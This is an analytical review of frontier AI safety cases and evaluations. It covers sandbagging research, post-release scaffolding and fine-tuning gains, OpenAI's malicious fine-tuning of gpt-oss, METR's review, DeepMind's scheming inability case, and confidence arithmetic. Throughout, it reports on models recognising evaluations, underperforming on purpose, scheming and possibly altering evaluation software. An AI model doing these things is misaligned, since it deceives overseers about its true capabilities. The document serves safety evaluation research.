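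Evidence published in 2025 makes it hard to argue that later models are incapable of underperforming on purpose. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, published in July, cites research in which some frontier models showed awareness of being evaluated, and reports by OpenAI and Anthropic of sandbagging in some models. In December, Taylor and colleagues wrote that frontier models already had many of the abilities needed to sandbag, including the ability to recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it, to adjust their performance to resemble that of a weaker system, and to scheme strategically in scenarios researchers had crafted.

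These findings do not show how often a model underperforms on a real test of dangerous abilities when nobody has set it up to. Taylor and colleagues also thought it unlikely that current models could sandbag without basic monitoring detecting it, though they noted growing doubts about how long such monitoring would stay reliable. Part of that monitoring is reading a model's written reasoning, which would be much less useful if models could plan without writing the plan down.

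The 2024 judgement could therefore still be right about what models usually do. But a developer can no longer cite it as a general fact about frontier models, and needs evidence about the model it wants to release. The best-tested way to get that evidence is to fine-tune the model on correct demonstrations.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests ways to test whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Testers can run the same tasks in different settings, with and without signs of monitoring, and look for sudden improvements. They can add small random changes to the model's parameters, which should gradually weaken a model that is doing its best but may at first improve one that is holding back. They can also force the model to vary its answers, which makes a consistent pretence harder to keep up.

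None of these yet gives complete assurance, according to the paper. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the random-change test after their audit, when they already knew the answers. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the auditors win.

A large difference between a model's scores on a monitored test and an apparently unmonitored one would be good evidence of sandbagging, but equal scores would be weaker evidence against it, because a model that recognised both as tests might underperform equally on both.

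## What scaffolding and fine-tuning add after the test

Suppose the testers in the water-plant example made no mistakes. They gave the model good tools and a generous budget, checked that it was not holding back, and found that its best score was 9 out of 40. A year later, the developer has not changed the model, but a user has written better agent software for it, given it a memory of its earlier attempts, and fine-tuned a copy on a few hundred solved puzzles. Although the score was accurate for the test, it is no longer a good guide to what someone could do with the model.

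### Gains from cheap changes

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such improvements. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they reviewed published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C reaches some score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need C′ to reach that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

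Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on these tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing power as Toolformer's original training.

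Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The review estimates that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million, so 1% would be about $500,000. Many more people could afford that than could afford to train the model.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say that they are not highly confident in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to the kind of task measured, since a calculator does little to improve a model's French. Developers have since built some of these enhancements into their models. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to browse the web and to reason at length before it published the weights, so its testers already had both.

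In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that assumed an attacker with very little money. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, on the school-level hacking puzzles of InterCode-CTF. They removed 10 puzzles that nobody could solve and used 54 of the rest for development and 36 for measurement. With up to 20 rounds of interaction and a single attempt, the agent solved 58% of the 36.

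The researchers then limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36. They gave the agent no solutions, no human advice and no help from a stronger model. Within these limits they tried five changes: more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model revised after a failure, training on the model's own successes, and a workflow that the model revised itself. The best change raised the share of puzzles solved by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to above 81%, or from about 21 puzzles to 29.

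Some of that gain comes from the extra attempts, because the baseline allowed only one. The gains were largest on targets that an attacker can reset and try again. On other targets, an attacker has to make all the improvements beforehand and then succeed on the first attempt.

Further training also helped only up to a point. After five passes through just 33 of its own successful runs, the model did better on the new puzzles however many attempts it had. After ten passes, its answers had become less varied, and it did worse when it had many attempts.

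The 40% figure comes from one mid-sized model on easy puzzles, where it had plenty of room to improve, so it does not carry over to a stronger model or a harder test. It is probably too low for a determined attacker, who would also use outside help. Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's of o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some had varied the number or length of attempts, but none had let the model revise its prompts or workflow or train on its own successes.

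A 40% improvement would raise the water-plant model's score from 9 puzzles to between 12 and 13, well short of the threshold of 18. If the gains multiplied, two such improvements would raise it to 17.6 and three to 24.7. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers combine enhancements with some success, but could not say how large the total gain might be.

### One component out of eleven

Developers also add to a model themselves when they turn it into a product. The eleven components in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* show how much they may add:

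| Part of the system | Components | Role in an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| People | The developer who sets the task; the reviewer who approves the work | The developer supplies goals and information; the reviewer is a safeguard |
| Agent software | The orchestrator that runs the agent; the assembly of prompts and context; the memory | Adds ability |
| Language model | The model itself | The component DeepMind tested |
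| Tools | The gateway to code execution, the command line and other services | Adds ability |
| Controls | Access rules; monitors; logs; escalation to staff who can intervene | Safeguards |

Inability is supposed to hold without safeguards, so testers should include everything that adds ability and leave out the monitors, the logs and the human reviewer. DeepMind's case did nearly the opposite, relying on human oversight while its tests gave little evidence of what memory and a full set of internal tools would add.

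The count of one in eleven is slightly harsh, because DeepMind's awareness tasks had the model work as an agent on a computer, which gave it some scaffolding. But DeepMind did not describe the scaffolding it would use in deployment, how many copies would run, or what would happen when it updated the model. Another team might divide the system into eight parts or fifteen, but the objection depends only on whether the parts DeepMind left out could supply abilities that the model lacks by itself.

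A company that keeps its model on its own servers can answer this doubt by testing the whole product and repeating the test whenever it changes a part. A company that publishes the weights has no single product to test, because every user can build a different system around them. The best it can do is build and test the most dangerous system it can.

### The gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b is the most thorough published attempt of the three cases. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned one near-final version of the model for biology and another for hacking, and ran both at the highest reasoning setting.

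In early trials gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, so the researchers built training data for that skill. They had o3 introduce errors into published procedures and rewarded gpt-oss for finding them. They added public and in-house sets of biology questions, and browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long web searches. They point out that assembling all this probably took more expertise than a novice has.

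OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which were school-level, college-level or of unclassified difficulty. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. The model had a command line and a web browser. The researchers blocked sites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

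The results, from the study and from the model card by OpenAI, were:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the experts' score of about 20% |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
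| ProtocolQA: faults in published procedures | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench: faults in unpublished procedures | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
| SecureBio's four automated tests | About equal on average | No overall comparison |
| Professional hacking challenges | Three points lower | No human baseline |
| Five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No human baseline |

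The study and the card used slightly different versions of the model, so their figures do not match exactly. On the multiple-choice questions, for instance, gpt-oss scores a point higher than o3 in the study, while o3 ranks first in the card.

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither could help the hacking version much, since the original model never refused the hacking tests and the web was of little use. The fine-tuned hacking model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

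OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and scaffolding that chose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. But OpenAI estimates that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. It considers that many tries feasible for a well-resourced attacker who can practise out of sight, but a deterrent for one who has to avoid detection on a live system.

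Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's hacking failures were general ones, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools, and dropping promising approaches too soon. They reasonably infer that more training on hacking would not fix these. Better scaffolding might, however, and a user could build it after release. They describe their own scaffolding as basic and note that other researchers have had better results by letting an agent track its progress and delegate work to sub-agents. The hacking result is therefore fairly good evidence that further training would not add much capability, but weaker evidence that better scaffolding would not.

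### Comparison with other open models

OpenAI ran the biology tests on three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to find out how much releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable. It was about level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three on the long written questions. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin, with or without the malicious fine-tuning. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned version led DeepSeek by about 3 to 5 points.

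OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so gpt-oss looks more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. For a developer estimating how much danger its release adds, this errs on the side of caution. The TroubleshootingBench result still counts against the claim that gpt-oss adds little, because the questions are based on procedures that are not available online and no model could have memorised the answers. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

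The comparison also depended on when it was made. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, too late for SecureBio to include them, and OpenAI relies on them in the model card to conclude that gpt-oss does not significantly advance the field. A few weeks earlier, the case for releasing the same model with the same scores would have been weaker.

### Can o3 carry the argument?

OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss depends on ranking it below o3 and on having judged o3 correctly.

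gpt-oss and o3 are closer than the study's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, but the two scored about the same in SecureBio's automated tests. OpenAI's model card reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both could be true, since SecureBio also used longer tasks and tested the model by hand. In hacking, the three-point gap is about the size of the uncertainty, and the tests on simulated networks cannot rank the two models because both scored zero.

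The researchers did not fine-tune o3 to be dangerous. They used a version without refusals for biology and the ordinary version, which refused 0.7% of the time, for hacking. With the same fine-tuning, o3 would probably have pulled further ahead, so the unequal treatment probably doesn't undermine its higher ranking.

The claim that o3 is below High is harder to defend. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold in biology because it beat the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI then added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scores below the experts, although that baseline comes from only 12 people. Both tests on which o3 falls short measure nearly the same skill, finding what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

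If that skill is the real obstacle for a novice, two tests of it may be enough. OpenAI can also point out that it trained gpt-oss specifically to find such faults, and the model still fell short of the experts. That is better evidence of inability than the comparison with o3, because it concerns the model OpenAI was about to publish. The tests give little protection beyond this one skill.

The earlier doubts about elicitation also apply to o3. In the model card, OpenAI warns that o3's hacking scores are probably lower bounds, since better scaffolding could raise them substantially. If the scores understate o3's ability, o3 may already have been at High, and a slightly weaker model could be at High too.

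The verdict on o3 also applied to a model on OpenAI's servers, and outsiders had no copy of its weights to improve. If OpenAI's safeguards helped keep o3 below High, that part of the verdict does not carry over to gpt-oss. A verdict that was sound for o3 may therefore leave too small a safety margin for a model that anyone can keep training for years.

### METR's seventeen recommendations

The limit of 14 business days ruled out the most useful response to some of these doubts. Collecting better expert data, for example, can take months, and an attacker with a published model has no such deadline.

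METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six for additional tests, three requests for information and one on mitigation. It marked six of the 17 as high urgency.

| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that overstated performance and retested all the models |
| Fine-tune on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added the procedures into which o3 had introduced errors |
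| Show how scores change with more computing power at test time | Published this for one biology test, and plots for hacking challenges |
| State the assumed attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Described the attacker in the study |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for High, with reasons | Explained the role of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

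METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. By METR's table, OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of the six for additional tests and one of the three requests for information, and it did not adopt the one recommendation on mitigation. These add up to eight, but METR's text gives the total as nine.

The appendix to the model card by OpenAI explains why it rejected three recommendations that reviewers had marked as high urgency:

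- **Use best-of-several scaffolding in every test.** OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little from repeating it in the rest. Its hacking results support that expectation for hacking.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly.** OpenAI answered that ProtocolQA gave a signal no other test did, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
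- **Measure what open and closed models could do together.** OpenAI answered that its closed models already answer nearly all the harmless stand-in questions, so a combined score would add little.

Keeping ProtocolQA also helped preserve the verdict on o3. Without that test, o3 would have been above the expert baseline on every biology test in METR's original count and below it only on the new TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI may still have been right to keep ProtocolQA, since removing a test that a model fails makes the remaining set easier to pass. But the verdict depended heavily on the choice of one or two tests.

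OpenAI's reason for rejecting the combined measurement is correct about the tests, but it does not resolve the doubt. A closed model answers the stand-in questions because they are harmless. It would refuse many truly dangerous requests, and an attacker would turn to an open model for those. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests would give little information about this.

The card does not name the reviewers whose recommendations were rejected. Those recommendations were probably not METR's, because METR considers all six of its urgent items at least partly addressed. This cannot be confirmed from the published counts, which do not match. OpenAI lists 12 urgent items among 22 recommendations, but METR made six of the urgent ones and other reviewers made at most five recommendations, so there should be at most 11 urgent items.

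METR was still concerned about the threshold after the study appeared and asked again for the criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests showing the updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI's reply may be accurate, but readers cannot check whether o3 or gpt-oss came near the thresholds.

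### Improvements that nobody can test in advance

OpenAI could imitate an attacker with the same methods and data it had, but not one with better data. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. For example, the hacking set covered cryptography puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A state intelligence service may have years of such examples and no reason to disclose them.

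How much such data could add depends on what further training does. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more likely to do what it can already do from training that expands what it can do. The training method does not determine which happens. Training on very good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour it already had.

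A careful tester could have found, before release, any ability that later training only draws out, but no test of the original model could have found ability that the training creates. In that case, the outcome depends on the attacker's data. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Its supervised training for hacking used solutions from another OpenAI model, so the results show little about what expert human demonstrations could have taught.

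OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of some related material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The researchers conclude that an attacker who put such material back might see no quick gains, but they also list the missing material among the reasons their worst-case estimate might be too low. Comparing two different models is not enough to settle whether restoring the material would help. Restoring it and testing gpt-oss again would be a more direct experiment.

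Another gap arises when attackers build on other people's work. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model would not cover a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the new weights. The start-up need not intend any harm. A novice could then start with a model that someone else had spent heavily to improve, so tests matched to the novice's skill and budget would understate the danger.

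Users had already published versions of other open models with the refusals removed, so the sequence is not far-fetched. But those versions are weak evidence about how often people publish a specialised model that is much more dangerous than the original, because removing refusals is much easier than adding skill.

### Monitoring, re-testing and expiry dates

Since developers cannot test for future improvements, they can limit how long they rely on a result. DeepMind set a four-month limit on its safety case, and according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card contains a similar rule. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the critical level.

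Any such period implies a rate of improvement. If a model scores s, danger begins at D, and users' improvements multiply the score by r each month, the verdict lasts for

t = log(D / s) / log r

months. For the water-plant model, with s = 9 and D = 18, the verdict lasts about 14 months if scores rise by 5% a month, 7 months at 10%, and just under 4 months at 20%. If the model had scored 15, it would last less than two months at 10%. A single period for every model therefore makes little sense, because a model near the threshold needs an earlier date than one far below it.

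Nobody has good figures for r, and improvement may not be steady. A user who makes one good change in an afternoon can use up several months of the allowance. The reviewers therefore want the safety case to give, in addition to a date, the events that would require a new assessment, such as a model update, a wider deployment, a jump in test scores or new information about threats. They also want a way to update the risk estimate after incidents and near misses, and a clear statement of when the case stops being valid. DeepMind gave no measurable criteria of this kind with its four months.

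The reviewers have another reason to expect DeepMind's safety case to expire early. Situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other people's minds make an AI product more useful, and DeepMind is working to give its models these abilities while relying on a safety case that is supposed to show they lack them.

Developers' general policies are often no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 25% on explaining how its assessments account for later enhancements. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" and allows the company to test more often or change its alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The assessors wanted to know which enhancements the company had considered and how it had forecast their effect. They also thought the framework should treat reasoning models separately, because users can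 often improve them just by spending more on computing power.

Re-testing is the strongest of the three replies because it measures what would otherwise be assumed. A developer could repeat the same tests every few months, starting from the same weights and using the best scaffolding and fine-tuning methods then available. It could also use the change in score to estimate r for the next period. Re-testing would still miss improvements that attackers had kept to themselves. Monitoring can catch some of these when they are used, at least while the model runs on the developer's servers.

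All three replies assume that the developer can respond if a model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested. The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards or withdraw access. OpenAI can do neither for gpt-oss, and it cannot see what users do with the model on their own computers. It could still follow the improvements that people publish and repeat its tests. If the model then reached High, OpenAI could warn governments and defenders or hold back its next open model.

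An expiry date on published weights therefore cannot limit the danger. Before release, the developer has to argue either that the model will stay below the threshold for as long as people use it, or that it will add little danger even if it crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expect that if AI keeps advancing at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High. They call for research on how to stop users training a model towards particular tasks, and for more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

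## How much confidence is left while doubts stand

Taken strictly, the Assurance 2.0 method leaves no confidence in any claim above a defeater that the developer hasn't settled. Such claims count as unsupported, and Barrett and colleagues call any probability attached to them meaningless. An executive deciding on a release will still want to know whether the open doubts are slight or serious, so Barrett and colleagues tried to assign numbers to the cyber template's eight defeaters and to a small part of its argument.

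The numbers measure confidence in the argument, not the chance of an attack. If a weather forecaster predicts sun, and her predictions of sun have been wrong one day in 20, our confidence in her forecast is 95%. Similarly, a model may pose no unacceptable risk even if the developer's argument for saying so deserves little confidence.

### Fifty instances of one model

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between. Barrett and colleagues had neither access to human experts nor time to engage them, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and turned up the model's randomness so the answers would differ.

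Each instance estimated the probability that a defeater would be sustained, meaning that an investigation would find it sound. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The researchers then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to instances whose answers varied less between rounds. An instance could therefore gain weight by being consistent without being accurate. One that repeated 70% five times would count for more than one that moved from 70% to 40% after reading a good objection.

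Seven of the eight defeaters received estimates ranging from 62%, for the objection that developers cannot see every later enhancement, to 73%, for the objection that attackers have better training data. The eighth, that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning, received 19%.

If the eight doubts were independent, these figures would imply about a 0.03% chance that none is sound. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be at most 27%, because the most likely doubt has a 73% chance of being sound. Either way, the published template probably has at least one real gap. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters with more work, so the figures are weak evidence about a finished safety case.

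### What the check against Metaculus supports

Barrett and colleagues first tried the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting site. All had appeared after 1 December 2023, and their answers were already known. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so the model should not have seen the outcomes.

The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters. A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. The human forecasters had an advantage because the comparison used their last predictions before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's data ended. Barrett and colleagues conclude that they can have preliminary confidence in using the panel on defeaters.

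The check supports less than that, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not show which events were more likely. The panel's estimates were less extreme than those on Metaculus, and seven of its eight estimates for the defeaters fell within 11 points of each other. Neighbouring estimates among those seven differ by one to four points, but each estimate had a standard deviation of four to seven points over ten runs. The figures therefore give little basis for ranking most of the seven.

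The small variation between runs shows that the procedure is repeatable, but ten runs of the same model can all make the same mistake.

The questions also differ in kind. A Metaculus question has a closing date and a definite answer, but whether a developer's puzzles miss important abilities is partly a matter of judgement, and nobody will publish a result to score the panel's 68% against. The 19% for scheming has a further weakness, because a model whose training data ended in October 2023 could not have learned from later evidence on sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues themselves expect human experts to make such estimates for now, perhaps with help from models.

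### From the parts to the whole

A developer with a probability for each part of an argument can combine them to get one for the conclusion. Let C be a claim, S₁ to Sₙ the claims that support it, and W the side-claim that they are enough to establish it. Assurance 2.0 offers two rules. The first multiplies the probabilities:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

The second adds up the doubts, where the doubt in a claim is one minus its probability, and gives a lower bound:

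P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))].

For a claim that rests directly on evidence, the probability of the claim given that evidence takes the place of the S terms.

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to an invented expansion of the template's argument about novel attacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three supporting claims:

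| Supporting claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of its side-claim | Product | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Another side-claim, that the three steps follow each other without delay, has a probability of 0.8. The first rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. Under the second rule, the doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is −0.5, which they report as 0 because a probability cannot be negative.

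Nothing in the table looks hopeless, yet the conclusion has almost no support. To reach 95% overall, the seven inputs would each have to be about 0.993 under either rule. The developer would have to be more than 99% sure, for example, that its managers would withdraw a profitable model within a day. A complete safety case has many more inputs, and the same arithmetic gives:

| Uncertain inputs | Probability each needs for 95% overall | Product if each is 99% | Lower bound if each is 99% |
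|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 82% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 37% | 0% |

Barrett and colleagues think it highly likely that confidence in a completed cyber case would drop very low, even to zero, under these rules. Some of that drop occurs because both rules treat every supporting claim as necessary. But if a developer took two days to detect an attack, three to update its safety case and one to withdraw the model, it would finish in six days, and the claim about seven days would be true even though one of its supporting claims was false.

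The rules also lower the score for every additional claim with any doubt attached, so a developer who splits a vague step into five careful ones can score lower than one who leaves it vague. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the score by hand to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective.

For these reasons they agree with the method's creators that the absolute figures should be given little weight and that the rules are better suited to comparisons. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend "what if" experiments over single estimates. In the example, raising the weakest input, detection, from 0.6 to 0.85 increases the product from 0.17 to 0.25. A developer can conclude from this that the next month's work should go into monitoring, even if neither product is a believable measure of safety.

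### When doubts have the same cause

The product rule assumes that the supporting claims are independent, meaning that learning one is false would not change the probability of the others. In the example, the same people and budget might support monitoring, revision and withdrawal, so one round of staff cuts could weaken all three. The lower bound does not need this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however they are related.

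Poor elicitation is the most important shared flaw in an inability argument, because the same weak scaffolding can lower the score on every test. Its effect on confidence depends on how the argument uses the tests. Suppose a developer needs three claims to hold, one for each threat model, and gives each a probability of 90%. The product rule gives a 73% chance that all three hold. But if the only doubt is a 10% chance that the same bad scaffolding hid the model's skills in all three tests, the claims are either all true or all false, and the right figure is 90%.

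Multiplying the confidence in each claim gives too high a figure if the assessors overlook a flaw that the tests share. They might look at each test separately, find nothing wrong, and give each of three claims 99%. The product is then 97%, although a 10% chance of bad scaffolding would limit overall confidence to 90%.

The assumption is also too optimistic when one test serves as a backup for another, as in DeepMind's either-or argument. The outside reviewers raised the same doubt about poor elicitation against both branches of that argument.

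Barrett and colleagues quote a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby's work that shows what a second piece of evidence is worth. If E₁ and E₂ are the first and second pieces, then

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁).

A second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. Suppose the water-plant model has failed the puzzles and the developer is 80% confident that it lacks the skill. If the testers reran the puzzles with the same scaffolding, an unable model might fail 99% of the time and an able but badly prompted one 95% of the time, so another failure would raise confidence only to 81%. If they first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, an unable model might fail 95% of the time and an able one 30% of the time, so a failure would raise confidence to 93%. These invented figures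 illustrate why a different kind of test can add more confidence than many repetitions of the old one.

### Counting doubts instead

Engineers who distrust probabilities can simply count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, describes this count as a "Baconian" probability, written x|y when the developer has resolved x of y known defeaters. The cyber template would score 0|8, because its writers suggest ways to resolve some of the defeaters but carry none of them out.

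This kind of score avoids false precision, but it gives every doubt the same weight. A developer who resolved six minor defeaters and left two fatal ones would score 6|8, and could raise that to 16|18 by listing and dismissing ten trivial doubts. The method also does not specify how much confidence should rise as more defeaters are resolved.

Barrett and colleagues report that of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Many doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a more realistic aim is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them.

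### The limit of testing a black box

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, no amount of black-box testing, in which testers see only a system's inputs and outputs, would be enough by itself. The reviewers say that safety engineers typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm fails with a probability of around one in a billion. They say no known method can show this by black-box testing alone, because enough evidence is hard to collect and the assumptions behind the statistics are open to doubt.

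By the formula given earlier for repeated attempts, testers need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion. At the $10 that AISI reported for a long hacking attempt, those trials would cost $30 billion. DeepMind ran 16 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four. Even if all 16 had measured the same ability and the model had failed every one, the result would have been compatible with a success rate of 17% at 95% confidence.

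More money would not remove the second difficulty, which is that the formula assumes the trials resemble the situations the model will meet later. Attackers choose their own tasks, and a scheming model may recognise a test. The reviewers add that tests of stealth will eventually stop working, because a sufficiently stealthy model would by definition defeat them. DeepMind offered no argument that this had not already happened.

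One reply is that the standard does not fit a claim about capability. A failure rate describes how often a component breaks in repeated use, but a model that cannot write a working exploit will not succeed by luck once in a billion attempts. The reply is strongest for a model far below the threshold. Near the threshold, a model may succeed occasionally. One of the reviewers' first objections to DeepMind's case, which they did not develop, was that it treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing. This objection weakens the reply, because an ability that appears in one attempt in 10,000 would matter for a model that does millions of tasks.

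The reviewers also do not say whether their figure applies per hour, per task or per deployment, which makes a large difference for a system with many copies running at once.

Another reply is that not every system needs the strictest standard. Barrett and colleagues assumed that cyber misuse of early-2025 models was still at the lower end of the range of safety-critical problems, where a developer could accept less confidence. That assumption is now hard to defend, given the simulated network attacks that AISI recorded in its tests in 2026. The reviewers rated DeepMind's case as highly critical because the possible harm was severe, many people could be exposed to it, and covert behaviour would be hard to control. The number of people exposed depends on what DeepMind meant by internal deployment, which could cover one research company or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, but the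 reviewers considered the exposure substantial either way.

DeepMind could also say that it published the paper as research, not as the basis for a release, and the reviewers could not rule this out. The reviewers attribute the gaps they found to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular. If the paper was exploratory, the one-in-a-billion standard is the wrong test for it, but DeepMind would then need another argument for deploying the model.

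These replies weaken the criticism but don't fully answer it. One in a billion is probably the wrong target for a capability claim, but behavioural tests were almost the only evidence DeepMind offered. Other industries combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, reasons drawn from the design, checks on how the organisation works, and independent assessment. By the formula for a second piece of evidence, these other sources should add more confidence than another set of similar tasks would. The reviewers especially want assurance about the testing process. A model with access to the company's code might alter the software that evaluates it, and a result for one version of a model does not automatically apply to the next.

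### Which doubts to settle first

Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to deal with every defeater, but the order in which it does so affects how soon it discovers a fatal one and how much work is wasted before then. If the model is already in use, finding a fatal defeater sooner also reduces the time people are exposed to the danger.

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers first address the defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system if they proved sound. In the water-plant example, the developer should therefore address the objection that the puzzles contain no industrial controllers before the doubt about the token budget. If the developer has to replace the puzzles, any work on the token budget for the old ones will have been wasted.

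For the remaining defeaters, the developer calculates a score:

score = (w₁ × P + w₂ × I) / (w₃ × E).

P is the probability that the defeater is sound. I is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted the defeater. E is the effort needed to settle the defeater, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three w's are weights that the team chooses in advance.

Barrett and colleagues apply this to two doubts about the seven-day claim, using invented figures instead of the panel's estimates and setting every weight to 1:

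| Doubt | P | I | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks can go unnoticed for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers under pressure would keep the model online | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developer should investigate the monitoring doubt first. I hardly affects this result, since leaving it out gives 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues note that I is about ten times smaller than P and advise teams to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

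The score also mixes two aims, finding fatal doubts and raising confidence. A high P is a reason to investigate a defeater early, because it may invalidate the case. But the developer gains I only if the defeater is unsound, which has probability 1 − P. A team that wanted to raise confidence fastest would rank doubts by (1 − P) × I / E, which gives 0.033 for the monitoring doubt and 0.013 for the other. This is the same order the original score gives, but the two could differ in other cases. Before a release, finding fatal doubts is the better aim, because a high confidence score is worthless if one remains.

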